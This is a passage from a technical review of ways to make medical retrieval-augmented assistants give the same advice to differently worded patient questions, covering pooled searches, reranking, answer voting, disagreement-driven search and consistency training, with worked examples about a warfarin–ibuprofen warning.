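With four passages from each search, the warning ranks third and the generator receives it. With five, the warning ranks last and the generator doesn't receive it for either patient, even though a search with one patient's own wording had retrieved it. In that case, pooling would have given both patients the same evidence but made the advice worse.

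Averaging the similarity scores from the original example would have kept the warning in third place in both cases. Rank fusion does not account for how close the scores were. IteraSim RAG uses it because vague and specific queries can produce scores on different scales. BM25 and embedding scores are not directly comparable either, so a system cannot combine them by simply averaging the raw numbers. A developer should try several list lengths and check how often each preserves the required warnings.

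Both patients get the same pool only if the system searches with the same set of wordings for each. If a language model rewords each patient's question separately, the pools will probably be more alike than the results of single searches, but not identical. Including the standard form in both sets of searches would increase the overlap.

Removing duplicates can also discard distinct passages. IteraSim RAG treats passages as duplicates if their first 120 characters match, but two passages in a medical corpus could start with the same heading and give different doses. The system should therefore compare the full text.

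### Rewrites that retrieve different passages

In *SPARC-RAG*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) seem to want different rewordings to retrieve different documents rather than the same ones. They trained a language model to write rewordings that together find more of the necessary evidence. After training, the overlap between the documents retrieved by different rewordings fell by up to 27.4%, and recall rose by 13.1% on average for a model with 7 billion parameters.

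This does not necessarily conflict with stable retrieval, because the overlap they measured is between searches for the same patient. Suppose one patient's first search returns passages A, B and C, and the second returns D, E and F. Another patient's first search returns A, D and E, and the second returns B, C and F. Neither patient's two searches share any passages, but both patients end up with the same six. If both searches for a patient returned A, B and C, the second would add nothing.

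A tester should therefore measure the overlap between the final pools for different patients' wordings. Yang, Deng and colleagues did not do this, and they tested only general questions, so we don't know whether their method makes the evidence more stable. The method might even make the evidence less stable, because it uses language models to choose the most promising search path, merge the evidence and decide whether to continue, and the wording could affect each decision.

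### Longer lists and rerankers

Increasing k can keep a passage that rewording has pushed down the ranking, but the generator may still not get enough evidence. In the expert evaluation by Kim and colleagues, sixteen passages covered 53.6% of the must-have statements for patients' questions, and for a quarter of those questions none of the passages was relevant. Retrieving more passages improved coverage only gradually and increased the share of irrelevant text. A longer list can also include contradictory passages, and a specialised generator may not solve that problem. In *Contradictions in Context*, a medically trained model did not consistently outperform general-purpose ones.

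A reranker lets the system retrieve many passages but give the generator only a few. The reranker processes the question and each passage together instead of comparing vectors calculated separately. Cao and colleagues reported that reranking improved retrieval by 16.56% for reworded questions and 7.40% for the originals. Answer accuracy rose by 8.50% for reworded questions and 1.83% for the originals.

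The published recall scores show that the retrieval averages come from one retriever, ModernBERT, on one question set, PopQA. On MS MARCO, the same calculation gives gains of only about 6% for reworded questions and 12% for the originals. The table shows how much recall in the top five fell after rewording, relative to the original questions.

| Change to the question | PopQA, no reranker | PopQA, reranker | MS MARCO, no reranker | MS MARCO, reranker |
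|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 22% | 13% | 12% | 10% |
| Informal wording | 14% | 5% | 16% | 22% |
| Polite wording | 11% | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| Harder to read | 18% | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| Round-trip translation | 30% | 25% | 18% | 19% |

On PopQA, the reranker reduced the loss for every kind of rewording. On MS MARCO, it increased the loss for all except typing errors, mostly because it improved retrieval more for the original questions than for the reworded ones. It made retrieval slightly worse for the harder-to-read questions.

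A reranker takes the question as input, so its results can also depend on wording. *The Fusion Tax* (2026), an analysis of when combining search methods hurts, points out that rerankers depend on the kinds of candidates they were trained on. Cao and colleagues' reranker was trained on MS MARCO, so it may have suited the original MS MARCO questions better than the rewritten ones. A medical developer should test a reranker on questions in patients' own words before relying on it.

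A reranker also can't recover a passage that the first search missed. The top 100 passages contained the answer for 83% of the original PopQA questions and 74% of the misspelled ones, and even a perfect reranker working on those passages could not have raised either figure.

Reranking can undo the benefit of pooling. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) describes an industrial system that pooled the results for two wordings and then reranked them against one wording or the other. If the reranker uses the patient's wording, the final order can depend on that wording even if the pool does not. Reranking against the standard form would avoid this. *The Fusion Tax* reports that an industrial study of this kind of pooling found that reranking and cutting the list "largely neutralized" the gain in recall. Rerankers also become less effective as the number of candidates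 grows, so adding more searches can eventually make the results worse.

### Searching with an invented answer

With Hypothetical Document Embeddings (HyDE), a language model invents an answer and the system searches for passages that resemble it. The idea is that an answer looks more like a document than a question does, even if its facts are wrong.

The benefits have been small. In Cao and colleagues' test with ModernBERT, HyDE improved retrieval by an average of 2.61% for four kinds of rewording but reduced it by 11% for round-trip translations. It also reduced retrieval by 5.43% for the original questions, so the gap between original and reworded questions narrowed partly because the originals did worse. Translation had damaged some of the names, and searching with an invented answer about the wrong person may have made those results even worse.

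Yang, Amar and colleagues also tested HyDE on their health articles. It ranked the source article first for 47% of rephrased questions and 52% of new ones, compared with 44% and 50% for an ordinary search.

In medicine, mistakes in the invented answer could also skew the search. If the model writes that Advil is safe with a blood thinner, the search may favour passages about using Advil over the warning against combining the two. The invented answer may also vary between runs, so the same question could return different passages each time when it would otherwise return the same ones.

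### Giving the generator whole documents

The surest way to keep wording from changing which parts of a document the generator receives is to give it the whole document. HERO-QA, the retrieval system in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, does this for any transplant handbook of up to 80,000 characters. At about four characters per token, that limit is roughly 20,000 tokens, or ten times as much text as five 400-token passages.

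This does not settle which handbook to use, a problem the researchers avoided by answering each question from one specified handbook at a time. A hospital with a single handbook could do the same, but an assistant with many sources must still choose among them, and the question's wording could affect its choice. The generator may also overlook a warning in a long document.

For longer handbooks, HERO-QA combines several of the methods described above. It cuts sections into overlapping passages of 160 words and starts each with its section heading. It then runs four searches, using embeddings, BM25 on the passages, BM25 on whole sections, and BM25 on headings. The heading search can find a relevant section even if its text uses different words from the question. Rank fusion merges the results, a reranker reorders them, and the system expands the best passages to include their full sections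 and the neighbouring ones. The generator receives the top five expanded passages.

If the retrieved evidence looks weak, the system gives the generator the whole handbook instead. This is a sensible safeguard, but it could be triggered for one patient and not for another who asks the same question in different words. The developer should log when it happens, as HERO-QA does, and test whether it changes the advice.

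Zhang and colleagues also got better results from longer texts. Their system searched for relevant web pages, then gave the generator either the full pages or extracts. With full pages, its answers to factual questions contained 75% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 63% with extracts. The score on a measure that penalises long answers also rose, from 0.23 to 0.28. Extracting the best sentences sometimes removed the context needed to understand them.

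### Cost and delay

The methods add different amounts of work and leave different problems unsolved.

| Method | Extra work for each question | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction and vocabulary lookup | Very little | Ambiguous terms; wrong corrections |
| Rewriting by a language model | One model call before the search | Lost details; different rewrites |
| Prepared questions | Almost none, after thousands of model calls in advance | Questions nobody prepared; look-alikes |
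| Several searches with rank fusion | Several searches, usually after a model call to write the rewordings | Passages that only one wording finds |
| HyDE | One model call to write an answer before the search | An invented answer that misleads the search |
| Reranking | A comparison of the question with each candidate | Passages missing from the candidates; sensitivity to wording |
| Whole documents | Much more text for the generator to read | Choosing the wrong document; overlooked warnings |

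A rewriter adds a delay that the patient notices, because the search cannot start until the rewordings are ready. The system can then search with all of them at once. Prepared questions avoid this delay, but the developer must write new ones whenever the corpus changes. Verily's researchers also suggested checking which other articles could answer each prepared question. Checking every combination would take about three million model calls (4,800 × 630), so they proposed checking only the most similar pairs.

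More searching also brings diminishing returns. In the SPARC-RAG tests, two parallel searches gave the best balance between answer quality and computation. Four found more evidence but used much more computation. The delay grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel searches and rounds. Training the system to write better rewordings and stop at the right time reduced the smaller model's computation by about 60% and improved its answers.

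### Accuracy is not enough

The medical tests of these methods measured whether the system found the right document or gave a good answer, not whether different wordings led to the same advice. Verily's researchers came closest by testing rephrased questions, but did not compare the passages or answers across several wordings of the same question. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured consistency using 92,856 rewordings of 26,850 medical questions, but their models answered from chest X-rays and did not search documents.

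A remedy could improve accuracy without making the advice more stable, or make it more stable by giving everyone the same incomplete evidence.

To find out, a developer can run the same rewordings with and without each remedy, using an unchanged corpus and generator. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | No remedy | Normalization | Pooled searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval overlap between rewordings | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
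| Searches that find the required warning | 80% | 76% | 91% |
| End-to-end consistency | 70% | 86% | 84% |
| Look-alike questions that get the wrong advice | 5% | 14% | 6% |

Normalization has the highest overlap and consistency here, but it finds fewer warnings than the original search and more often confuses look-alike questions. Pooling is almost as consistent and finds warnings much more often, so it would be the safer choice for this assistant.

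## Combining answers and training for agreement

Even when the search is stable, the generator responds differently to different wordings. In the general-question tests, at least half of the disagreement remained on every question set when all wordings got the same passages. Developers can address this by combining several generated answers or by training the generator to give matching answers to different wordings.

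### From several answers to one

Answer aggregation starts with several wordings of the patient's question, as pooled searching does. But instead of merging the passages, the system searches and writes an answer for each wording separately, then compares the answers. Suppose five wordings of the warfarin question produce two answers that warn against ibuprofen and three that don't. The system can respond in four ways:

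| Response | What the patient receives |
|---|---|
| Vote | The majority's advice, without the warning |
| Merge | One answer that combines the five and includes the warning |
| Search again | A new answer, written after a search on whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner |
| Decline | A message that the assistant cannot answer reliably, and advice to ask a pharmacist |

Voting is the simplest response, and here it is the only one certain to lose the warning.

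### When a majority helps

Suppose each of five answers has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 83.7%

If each answer has only a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives 31.7%, so voting makes the advice less accurate but more consistent. The last two columns of the table below show how often two patients would get the same result, either both right or both wrong.

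| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that a majority of five is right | Patients agree, one answer each | Patients agree, majority of five each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 83.7% | 58% | 73% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 52% | 57% |

The 40% case assumes only two possible results. If wrong answers are spread over many options, the right one can win with two votes out of five. Self-consistency, the usual name for voting among a model's own answers, relies on this. But when the error is an omission, the wrong answers are counted together. Every answer without the bleeding warning is a vote against including it, whatever else the answer contains.

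The calculation also assumes independence. If all five searches return the same misleading passage and the generator follows it each time, the five answers are wrong together, and voting gains nothing for five times the work. For cases in between, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of right answers:

variance = p(1 − p) / N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

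Here p is the chance that one answer is right, N is the number of answers, and ρ is the average correlation between them. The part in square brackets is the design effect from the sample-size calculation for rewordings, so N answers carry as much information as N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8, independent ones.

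Using several different models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that confident errors recurred across models from different companies more often than chance would explain. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but those that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the shortfall may come from giving weaker models a vote. Still, five answers from one model searching one corpus probably share more errors than answers from different models do.

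### Testing answers against other wordings

A system can also check whether an answer remains convincing when the question's wording changes. Sun, Liu and Shao (2026), in *CQC-RAG*, built a system that writes four rewordings, keeping every name unchanged, and reorders one shared set of passages for each. For each of the five wordings, the generator must quote the text that supports its answer before giving the answer. A second model then rates every answer under every wording, from 0 (invalid) to 1 (valid), and the system selects the answer with the highest score:

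score = mean rating − 0.5 × mean rating × variance of the ratings

An answer rated 0.9 under all five wordings scores 0.9, while one rated 1 under four wordings and 0.5 under the fifth has the same mean but scores 0.882. The penalty for instability is therefore small, and the score depends mostly on the mean.

Sun and colleagues compared this score with a majority vote on the same candidate answers. Selecting answers by the score gave an exactly correct answer for 60.4% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 58.2% for the vote. On MuSiQue, the figures were 32.9% and 27.0%. However, rewording contributed little to these results. Replacing the rewordings with random variation in the answers to the original question lowered accuracy by only about half a point on either set, while dropping the requirement to quote evidence first lowered it by 15.9 points on TriviaQA and 8.6 on MuSiQue. The system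 also cannot recover a warning that is missing from the shared set of passages, because none of the rewordings starts a new search.

### Why free-text advice needs more than a vote

Voting works only when a system can extract and standardise the answers, as *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) points out. A program can count how many answers chose option B, but two paragraphs of medical advice almost never match. Developers can instead use a language model to find the most common answer. For open-ended finance questions, *PoTRE* (2026) had a model read up to 16 answers and write the consensus. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) uses a model to decide which answers are equivalent before counting them. Such a model can make the same mistakes as any LLM judge, including grouping an answer that has a warning with one that doesn't.

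There may also be no most common answer. Here are five invented answers to the warfarin question:

| Answer | Take paracetamol | Avoid ibuprofen | Get help for black stools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | – |
| 2 | Yes | – | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | – | – |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | – | – | Yes |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 3 |

No two answers give the same advice, so a vote on whole answers has no winner. Voting on each item separately is more workable. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a system for biomedical questions that does this when the answer is a list, keeping the items that appear in at least half of the models' answers. In the example, that rule would keep paracetamol and the advice about black stools but drop the warning against ibuprofen.

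A warning should therefore need fewer votes than other advice. If each of five answers independently has a 40% chance of including the warning, at least one will include it 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). But keeping every warning that appears even once also keeps mistakes. If each answer has a 10% chance of containing some unfounded warning, the merged answer will contain at least one 41% of the time. The system should keep a rare warning only if a retrieved passage supports it. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) takes a similar approach, deciding claim by claim what an answer may include, because the evidence can support one part of a medical answer and not another. The merged text also needs a check for contradictions, since one answer could include "take the lowest dose of ibuprofen" and another "avoid ibuprofen".

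### Turning disagreement into new searches

Disagreement can show the system what it needs to look up. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflict to Consensus*, built a medical system on this idea, called MA-RAG. It works in rounds:

1. A language model writes eight answers to the question, with some randomness so that they can differ.
2. If they disagree, the model identifies the points in dispute and writes search queries about them.
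3. The system retrieves passages for these queries from a medical corpus.
4. A small scoring model ranks the eight earlier answers by their likely quality.
5. The language model reads the new passages and the ranked answers, and writes eight new answers.

The process stops when the answers agree or after a set number of rounds. For the warfarin question, the answers would disagree about whether ibuprofen is safe, so the system would search for that next, even if the patient's wording had not led to the warning.

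Wu and colleagues tested MA-RAG on seven sets of multiple-choice medical questions, from licensing exams to expert-level cases. They ran it with Qwen3-8B, a small open language model.

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 55.4% |
| Voting among its answers | 56.7% |
| Several rounds of revision, without search | 58.7% |
| The same, with searches about the disagreements | 60.6% |
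| The same, with ranking of earlier answers (full MA-RAG) | 62.2% |

The full MA-RAG system gained 6.8 points, while ordinary voting gained only 1.3. Of the 6.8 points, 3.3 came from letting the model revise its answers and 1.9 from searching. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gained 5.5 points in total. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, MA-RAG raised accuracy from 16.1% to only 22.2%.

Accuracy rose from 57.5% after one round to 61.5% after two, but only to 62.2% after eight. Using eight answers per round instead of four added 2.2 points. But on MedXpertQA, the method took an average of 71 seconds per question, compared with 6 for the model alone, and generated about 25 times as much text.

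These results do not show whether MA-RAG makes advice less dependent on wording, because it generated its eight answers from one wording of each question and the tests did not include rewordings. MA-RAG also searches only if the first eight answers disagree, so, as in other adaptive systems, a patient's wording could determine whether it searches.

### Unanimous and wrong

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, ran MA-RAG with Qwen3-8B on four of the same question sets. They counted how often all eight first-round answers were identical, and how often those unanimous answers were wrong.

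| Question set | Unanimous in the first round | Wrong when unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

Immediate agreement was still a better sign of a correct answer than late agreement. On MedQA, 58.2% of answers were wrong when the model's answers didn't agree until the fourth round. One reason may be that, from the second round on, MA-RAG instructs the model to answer "towards lower entropy", meaning with less uncertainty. This encourages the answers to converge whether or not they are right.

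A confident wrong answer can mislead clinicians too. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the doctors had been trained to use AI.

ProbeGuard is a system for deciding when to withhold an answer. When the model's answers are unanimous, ProbeGuard prompts it to write two to four searches for evidence against that answer, such as exceptions, contraindications or updated guidelines. It retrieves up to eight documents and has the model answer eight more times with those documents in view. It instructs the model to take the challenge seriously but to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it.

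Across MedQA, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the original was wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was right. The content of the documents caused most of the changes. On MedQA, the challenging instructions without documents changed no majority answers, and unrelated documents changed only 1% of the wrong ones.

A changed answer is still weak evidence of an error, because right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones. On MedQA, 746 answers were unanimous, and 100 of them were wrong. The challenge changed 14 of the wrong answers and about 27 of the 646 right ones. If the system withheld all the changed answers, about two-thirds of those withheld would have been right, and the error rate would fall only from 13.4% to about 12.2% among the answers that remained.

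In addition to the majority's final choice, ProbeGuard therefore considers how many of the eight new answers match the original choice and whether the conclusions in the eight original explanations support one another. When one right and one wrong unanimous answer are picked at random from MedQA, the right one gets the higher combined score about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### What the guarantee covers

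To decide which questions ProbeGuard should answer based on this score, the developer sets a maximum error rate and runs it on questions with known answers. ProbeGuard looks for a score threshold that lets it answer as many questions as possible while passing a statistical test that the error rate is below the maximum. If future questions resemble the test questions, there is at least a 95% chance that the error rate among the answers it gives will stay within that maximum.

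With a 15% error limit, ProbeGuard answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, or about 32% of all MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. The limit was easy to meet, because the unanimous answers had an error rate of only 13.4% to begin with. The drop to 9.0% is the more useful result, though it required declining 45% of the unanimous questions. With a 10% limit, ProbeGuard could answer only after the researchers gave it more test questions, and then it answered 22%, with 6.5% wrong.

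The guarantee applies to an average over many questions, so it does not show whether a particular answer is safe. It also counts a trivial error the same as a missing warning about bleeding. A hospital would need to calibrate the program on questions from its own patients and repeat this whenever the mix of questions changed. ProbeGuard could not find any acceptable threshold even when two sets of exam questions were combined. Wang and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and models with about 8 billion parameters, so they do not know whether the method works for free-text advice.

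Whether a model declines to answer can depend on how the developer and the patient phrase things. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that giving medical models an explicit option to abstain affected their uncertainty much more than removing important details from the question did. Developers should therefore offer that option, but not assume that the model will detect when a patient has left out which blood thinner they take. Testers should also check whether the model makes the same choice to answer or abstain when the question is reworded.

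### Showing conflicting guidelines side by side

When respected sources disagree, voting or searching again may not settle the question, but the assistant can show the disagreement. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) did this for ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). The 2021 British guideline rejects graded exercise therapy, a programme of steadily increasing activity. A German review, which appraised the same trial data differently, reports some short-term benefit from treatments that the British guideline opposes or restricts.

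ARCagent has a list of four known conflicts, covering exercise therapy, cognitive behavioural therapy, diagnostic criteria and the name of the disease. If the patient's question matches a phrase on the list and the search returns conflicting sources, the program prompts the generator to present each position and name its source. Developers can update the list without retraining a model.

Chen tested the system on 1,200 questions. An LLM judge scored how many of the required points each answer covered, and three medical graduate students rated a sample of 50 question-answer pairs. All scores are out of 100.

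| System | All questions, LLM judge | Conflict questions, LLM judge | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 without search | 91.1 | 87.6 | 94.1 |
| ARCagent without adaptive retrieval | 89.3 | 86.2 | 89.5 |
| Full ARCagent | 95.3 | 92.5 | 93.6 |

The judge preferred ARCagent, but human raters scored it half a point below the same language model without search. Fifty pairs are too few to show which is better or to confirm the advantage the judge found. The simpler version of ARCagent did worse than the model alone on every measure in the table, another sign that adding passages does not always improve medical answers.

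The method also depends on wording. "Can I exercise with ME/CFS?" matches a phrase on the list, so the patient sees both positions. When a question matches no listed phrase, ARCagent ranks passages from known conflicts lower to avoid raising disputes the patient didn't ask about. A patient who asked about exercise in a phrase not on the list could therefore miss both the dispute and the most relevant passages. Chen reports no false alarms on unrelated questions but doesn't report how often the method misses conflicts.

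### Rewarding matching answers

Writing several answers to every question is expensive, so a developer may prefer to train the generator to agree with itself. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* introduces a training method for this, Con-RAG. For each training question, the researchers took six rewordings, ran a separate search for each, and had the generator write four answers per rewording, making 24. Each answer earned a reward for resembling the answers to the other rewordings:

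r(i, j) = 1 / [(n − 1) × g] × Σ sim(o(i, j), o(u, m))

Here o(i, j) is the jth answer to rewording i, n is the number of rewordings, g is the number of answers per rewording, and the sum covers every answer m to every rewording u other than i. With six rewordings and four answers each, the full formula compares each answer with 20 others. To save computation, the researchers compared each answer with only three of those, chosen at random.

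Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for answers to the same rewording, and less likely if it is below. Since the six searches often return different passages, the generator becomes more likely to produce content that it can draw from any of them.

For questions with short reference answers, the researchers added a second reward for matching the reference. For longer answers, they used only the similarity reward, with a small penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without that penalty, the generator could get high rewards by giving the same empty answer to every question, such as "ask your doctor" in a medical assistant.

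The table gives the consistency, in per cent, of Llama-3.1-8B before and after training, as judged by a larger model. "Gap" means the propagation gap, in percentage points.

| Question set | Reference answers used | End-to-end, before | End-to-end, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Yes | 77.8 | 91.3 | 10.7 | 1.7 |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 62.5 | 73.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
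| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Yes | 65.5 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 17.7 |
| MuSiQue | Yes | 48.2 | 72.3 | 21.5 | 20.4 |
| ELI5 | No | 62.8 | 72.7 | 11.4 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | No | 53.2 | 59.3 | 15.0 | 16.2 |

Consistency rose on every set, but the gap grew on three of the six. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 22.2% of answer pairs still disagreed after training, and giving every wording the same passages reduced that by 17.7 points. Training had fixed much of the generator's sensitivity to wording, so most of the remaining disagreement came from the search. For the questions from Natural Questions whose searches overlapped least, end-to-end consistency rose from 41.5% to 55.2%, but a gap of 19.6 points remained, down from 25.5.

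### Did the answers get better?

On TriviaQA, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 56% to 77%. Part of this gain came from the reward for matching reference answers. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, the share rose from 42.0% to 51.5% with the similarity reward alone and to 60.0% with both rewards. Some of the gain on other datasets may reflect tidier formatting. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 11 points, but the share of responses that contained the right answer anywhere rose by only 3.

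When Llama-3.1-8B was trained for agreement without reference answers, its accuracy, as graded by an LLM judge, rose from 74% to 78% on ELI5 and fell from 61% to 59% on Natural Questions. The researchers suggest that rewarding agreement can improve accuracy because a model is more likely to repeat a correct answer across wordings than an invented one. *Unanimously Wrong* shows how often that assumption can fail on difficult medical questions.

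Con-RAG did much better than training the generator to copy reference answers. On ELI5, training it to copy reduced consistency from 62.8% to 40.8% and accuracy from 74% to 51%. Some of Con-RAG's effect carried over to new questions. A generator trained with Con-RAG on Natural Questions reached 69.5% consistency on ELI5, with no loss of accuracy.

### What agreement can hide

All six question sets were general, so these gains may not carry over to medical advice. Even the longer type of training answer was at most 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, which leaves little room for a recommendation, its exceptions and the signs that call for urgent help.

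The researchers' similarity measure, BLEU, is a particular concern because it counts shared words and short phrases. "It is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin" and "It is not safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin" share eight of the nine words in the longer sentence, so BLEU would treat them as a close match. Replacing BLEU with an embedding-based measure gave about the same consistency on Natural Questions and used 37% more GPU power. The researchers did not test either measure on reversed medical advice.

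Rewarding similarity can also teach a generator to omit a warning. Suppose that 14 of the 20 answers to the other rewordings leave out the ibuprofen warning and six include it. If two answers of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9, and two of different kinds 0.6, the rewards are:

without the warning: (14 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.6) / 20 = 0.81

with the warning: (6 × 0.9 + 14 × 0.6) / 20 = 0.69

Training would then make the assistant more consistent and the warning rarer. A developer could keep the warning from becoming rarer by also rewarding the assistant for each item it includes from the clinician's list of required content, much as the researchers rewarded correct short answers.

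The researchers warn that consistency is not correctness, and that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative than an inconsistent one. They still prefer consistent errors to inconsistent ones because the outputs are at least predictable. That preference is doubtful for medical advice. An assistant that warns one patient in two about ibuprofen protects half of them, and testing it with reworded questions will expose the fault. The same test would miss the fault in an assistant that never gives the warning, even though every patient is left unprotected.

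Training for agreement could also disable the safeguards described above. MA-RAG searches when its answers disagree, and a merged answer can include a warning only if at least one version contains it. If the generator has learned to give the same answer every time, there is no disagreement to trigger a search and no other version to supply a missing warning. Before training, a developer should therefore record which questions produce conflicting answers and have clinicians review them, because training may remove the conflicts without correcting the errors.
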